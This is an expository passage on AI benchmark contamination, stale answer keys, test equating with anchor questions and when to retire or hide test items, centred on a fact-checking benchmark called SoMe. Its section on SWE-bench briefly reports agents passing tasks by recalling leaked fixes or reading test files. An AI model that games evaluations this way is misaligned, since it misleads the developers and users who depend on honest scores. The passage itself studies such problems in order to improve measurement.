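Leaked questions seem to raise scores on fixed benchmarks somewhat. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording MMLU questions lowered the accuracy of six models by 7 points on average and by about 20 in law and ethics. Rewording can also make a question harder for everyone, so the same changes should be tried on questions that no model has seen.

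SoMe's political claims are especially likely to end up in training data. For *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), researchers downloaded PolitiFact's entire archive, more than 25,000 claims with the articles explaining each verdict, and a company collecting training data could do the same. But a model that has seen an answer doesn't always remember it. In *DCR* (2025), researchers deliberately trained small models on the test data of LIAR2, a newer relative of SoMe's source, and the best still got only about 45% to 50% of the claims right. Larger models usually memorize more, so this result is only limited reassurance about the agents of late 2026.

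### New claims that models can already judge

Using only claims made after a model's training data ends does not rule out contamination. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 901 claims from the last quarter of 2025. Six models wrote a fact-check of each claim from memory, and the researchers compared the evidence in these fact-checks with the evidence professional fact-checkers had used. Depending on the model, 17% to 29% of the claims counted as contaminated because the model had produced much of the professionals' evidence from memory.

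The models then checked all the claims using web search. They scored 2 to 11 points higher on the contaminated claims in macro-F1, a measure that gives each kind of verdict equal weight. The ranking also differed between the two groups, with Gemini 3.0 Flash first on the contaminated claims and GPT-5.2 first on the rest.

However, the published examples look more like ordinary learning than leaked answers. One claim was that Barron Trump had announced a Senate run in 2028, and the models had learned when he was born and how old a senator must be. GPT-4o mini, whose training data ended in October 2023, also had more contaminated claims (23%) than GPT-5.2 (17%), whose data ended in August 2025. If leaks were the main cause, GPT-5.2 would be more likely to have the higher share. Contaminated claims may also be easier to check, which would explain part of the difference in scores.

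Comparing claims by date alone gives contradictory results. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70% on older claims to 49% on newer ones in *RealFactBench* (2025), but rose from 73% to 80% in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025). The newer claims may have differed in difficulty or been about earlier events. A benchmark could instead report one score for claims a model can judge from memory and another for claims that require a search. A platform could use the first score for recurring myths and the second for rumours about a storm that morning.

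### Answers that go out of date

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied the third effect in five popular benchmarks of factual knowledge. They picked questions whose answers change over time, such as which country has the most people, and searched the web for current answers. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers to these questions no longer matched the search results. Across eight models, 8% to 24% of the responses were up to date but marked wrong. The true figures may be somewhat lower, because a manual check found that the search returned a correct answer only about 90% of the time.

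On one benchmark, giving models an old passage made them more likely to repeat its outdated answer. In SoMe, where agents search a stored archive, old posts could have the same effect. If the answer key is equally old, an outdated answer is marked correct, but the score doesn't show whether the agent would notice on a live platform that its sources were out of date.

Some of SoMe's answers can't become outdated in this way. A record that a user liked a post in 2025 will always be correct, but it becomes weaker evidence about users as slang, jokes and platform features change. Other items need a date, because a claim that unemployment is at a record low may be true one year and false the next. If the question omits the date, an agent may lose points for knowing the latest figures.

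### Telling harder questions from weaker agents

Replacing old questions also means that scores on the old and new versions of a test are not directly comparable. *Module 6 Linking and Equating I CTT Methods* (2025), a teaching text, gives the example of a 40-question test whose average score rises from 27 to 30 when a new version is introduced. Without more information, nobody can tell whether the students improved or the new questions are easier.

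Equating adjusts the scores on one form of a test so that they mean the same as scores on another. It requires both forms to measure the same ability and their scores to be interchangeable afterwards (*Module 10 Linking and Equating II IRT Methods*, 2025). When different groups take the two forms, testers usually include the same questions, called anchors, in both. The anchors let testers separate differences between the groups from differences between the forms (*equate Package Vignette*).

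Suppose a benchmark has an old public form and a new private one. Leading commercial agents have taken the old form, but the maintainers test only weaker open models on the new one, because running a commercial model would usually mean sending the private questions to its developer. The commercial agents get 73% of the old questions right and the open models get 50% of the new ones, so the new form looks much harder.

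Both forms contain the same 20 anchors. In the Rasch model, the difference between ability and difficulty equals the log odds of success, ln(P/(1 − P)). If all agents within a group are equally able, the results might look like this:

| Questions | Stronger agents, old form | Weaker agents, new form | Gap in log odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchors | 82% | 62% | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 |
| All others | 73% | 50% | 1.0 − 0.0 = 1.0 |

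The anchor questions are identical on both forms, so the 1.0-logit gap on them must come from differences between the agents. The gap on the other questions is also 1.0 logits, so the new questions are exactly as hard as the old ones and looked harder only because stronger agents took the old form. If that gap had been 1.4 logits, the new questions would be 0.4 logits harder.

This calculation fails if the anchors leak. Suppose the commercial agents remember some of them and get 90% right. Their log odds rise to 2.2, the agents appear to differ by 1.7, and the maintainers wrongly conclude that the new questions are 0.7 logits easier than the old ones. They would then lower the scores of everyone who takes the new form. Anchors therefore need more protection than other questions, even though testers use them more often. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*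 (2026) notes that the anchors need to stay stable only as a set, so small changes that cancel out do no harm, but the changes from a leak would not cancel out because they would all be in the same direction.

Testing agents allows an alternative that is rarely possible with people. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that the same models can answer every question, so the models can connect the forms. An open model doesn't get tired or remember the first form when it takes the second. In the example, the maintainers could also run the open models on the old form. The models would again score 50%, unless they had seen that form in training.

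Either method needs enough data. With ten agents in each group, the ability gap estimated from the 20 anchors would have a standard error of at least 0.23, so a measured gap of 1.0 could reflect a true gap of about 0.5 to 1.5. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) estimates that detecting a 10% departure in how two versions' scores relate would require testing about 23 to 31 systems on both.

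In a 2011 study by Kim, Livingston and Lewis, listed in NCME's *SLE related Publications 2010 2022* (2026), borrowing information from earlier equatings gave better results with 50 or fewer test takers when the new form was about as hard as the old one, but worse results when the new form was much harder. Benchmark builders often want a much harder form because the best agents have nearly mastered the old one.

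Equating also can't connect tests of different skills. A new version of SoMe that asked agents to write replies would need its own scale.

### When to retire a question

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly because of the leaked fixes and partly because many of the remaining problems were faulty. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because an earlier model often failed them, and found serious flaws in 59.4%. These roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so an agent with no inside knowledge might not score much above 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%. Remembering the original fix may be the only way to pass a faulty problem, and GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

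OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and found fewer signs of memorization in it. But Shao and colleagues still classed 14 of 130 suspicious runs on that benchmark as positive, and some of these relied on public fixes or readable test files. They recommend a new audit whenever the tasks, agents, scaffolds or scoring change, because a stronger agent may find a shortcut that earlier ones missed.

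SoMe's maintainers could set rules for retiring questions in advance. They might withdraw a question when models can recite its text or stored answer, when experts no longer accept the answer, or when changing the evidence doesn't change what agents say. This would make it harder to drop questions because a favoured agent fails them. Every retired anchor question also weakens the link to earlier scores, so the maintainers would need to introduce replacements while the old anchors are still in use.

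### The costs of secrecy

Private questions are the most direct protection against leaks, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Readers can spot the problems with SoMe's "no" items and truth ratings only because Xue and colleagues published so much about them. With a secret test, they would have to trust the maintainers, who may have models of their own to promote. Writing good private tasks is also expensive, as OpenAI acknowledges, and parallel forms multiply the work.

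Limits on attempts also have drawbacks. A small team may need many runs to find out why its search requests fail, while a large company could get around a limit by using several accounts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design* describes a compromise called the Ladder, which publishes a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a clear margin. Each attempt then reveals little about the hidden questions. The method can't stop developers from tailoring agents to the general type of question, and it hides small improvements that honest developers want to see.

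The lab also suggests publishing a precise description of the skill and a practice test while keeping the scored test private. An agent that does well on the practice test but worse than expected on the private one has probably learned the practice test rather than the skill. The maintainers would first have to equate scores on the two tests, or they could mistake a lower score on a harder private test for evidence of cheating.

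SoMe could follow this plan by using its current questions as the practice test and having each private form cover a recent period. After retiring a form, the maintainers could release its questions, the archive and every agent's answers. Outsiders could then check the grading and reproduce the results, though they would find any errors too late to help people who had already chosen an agent.
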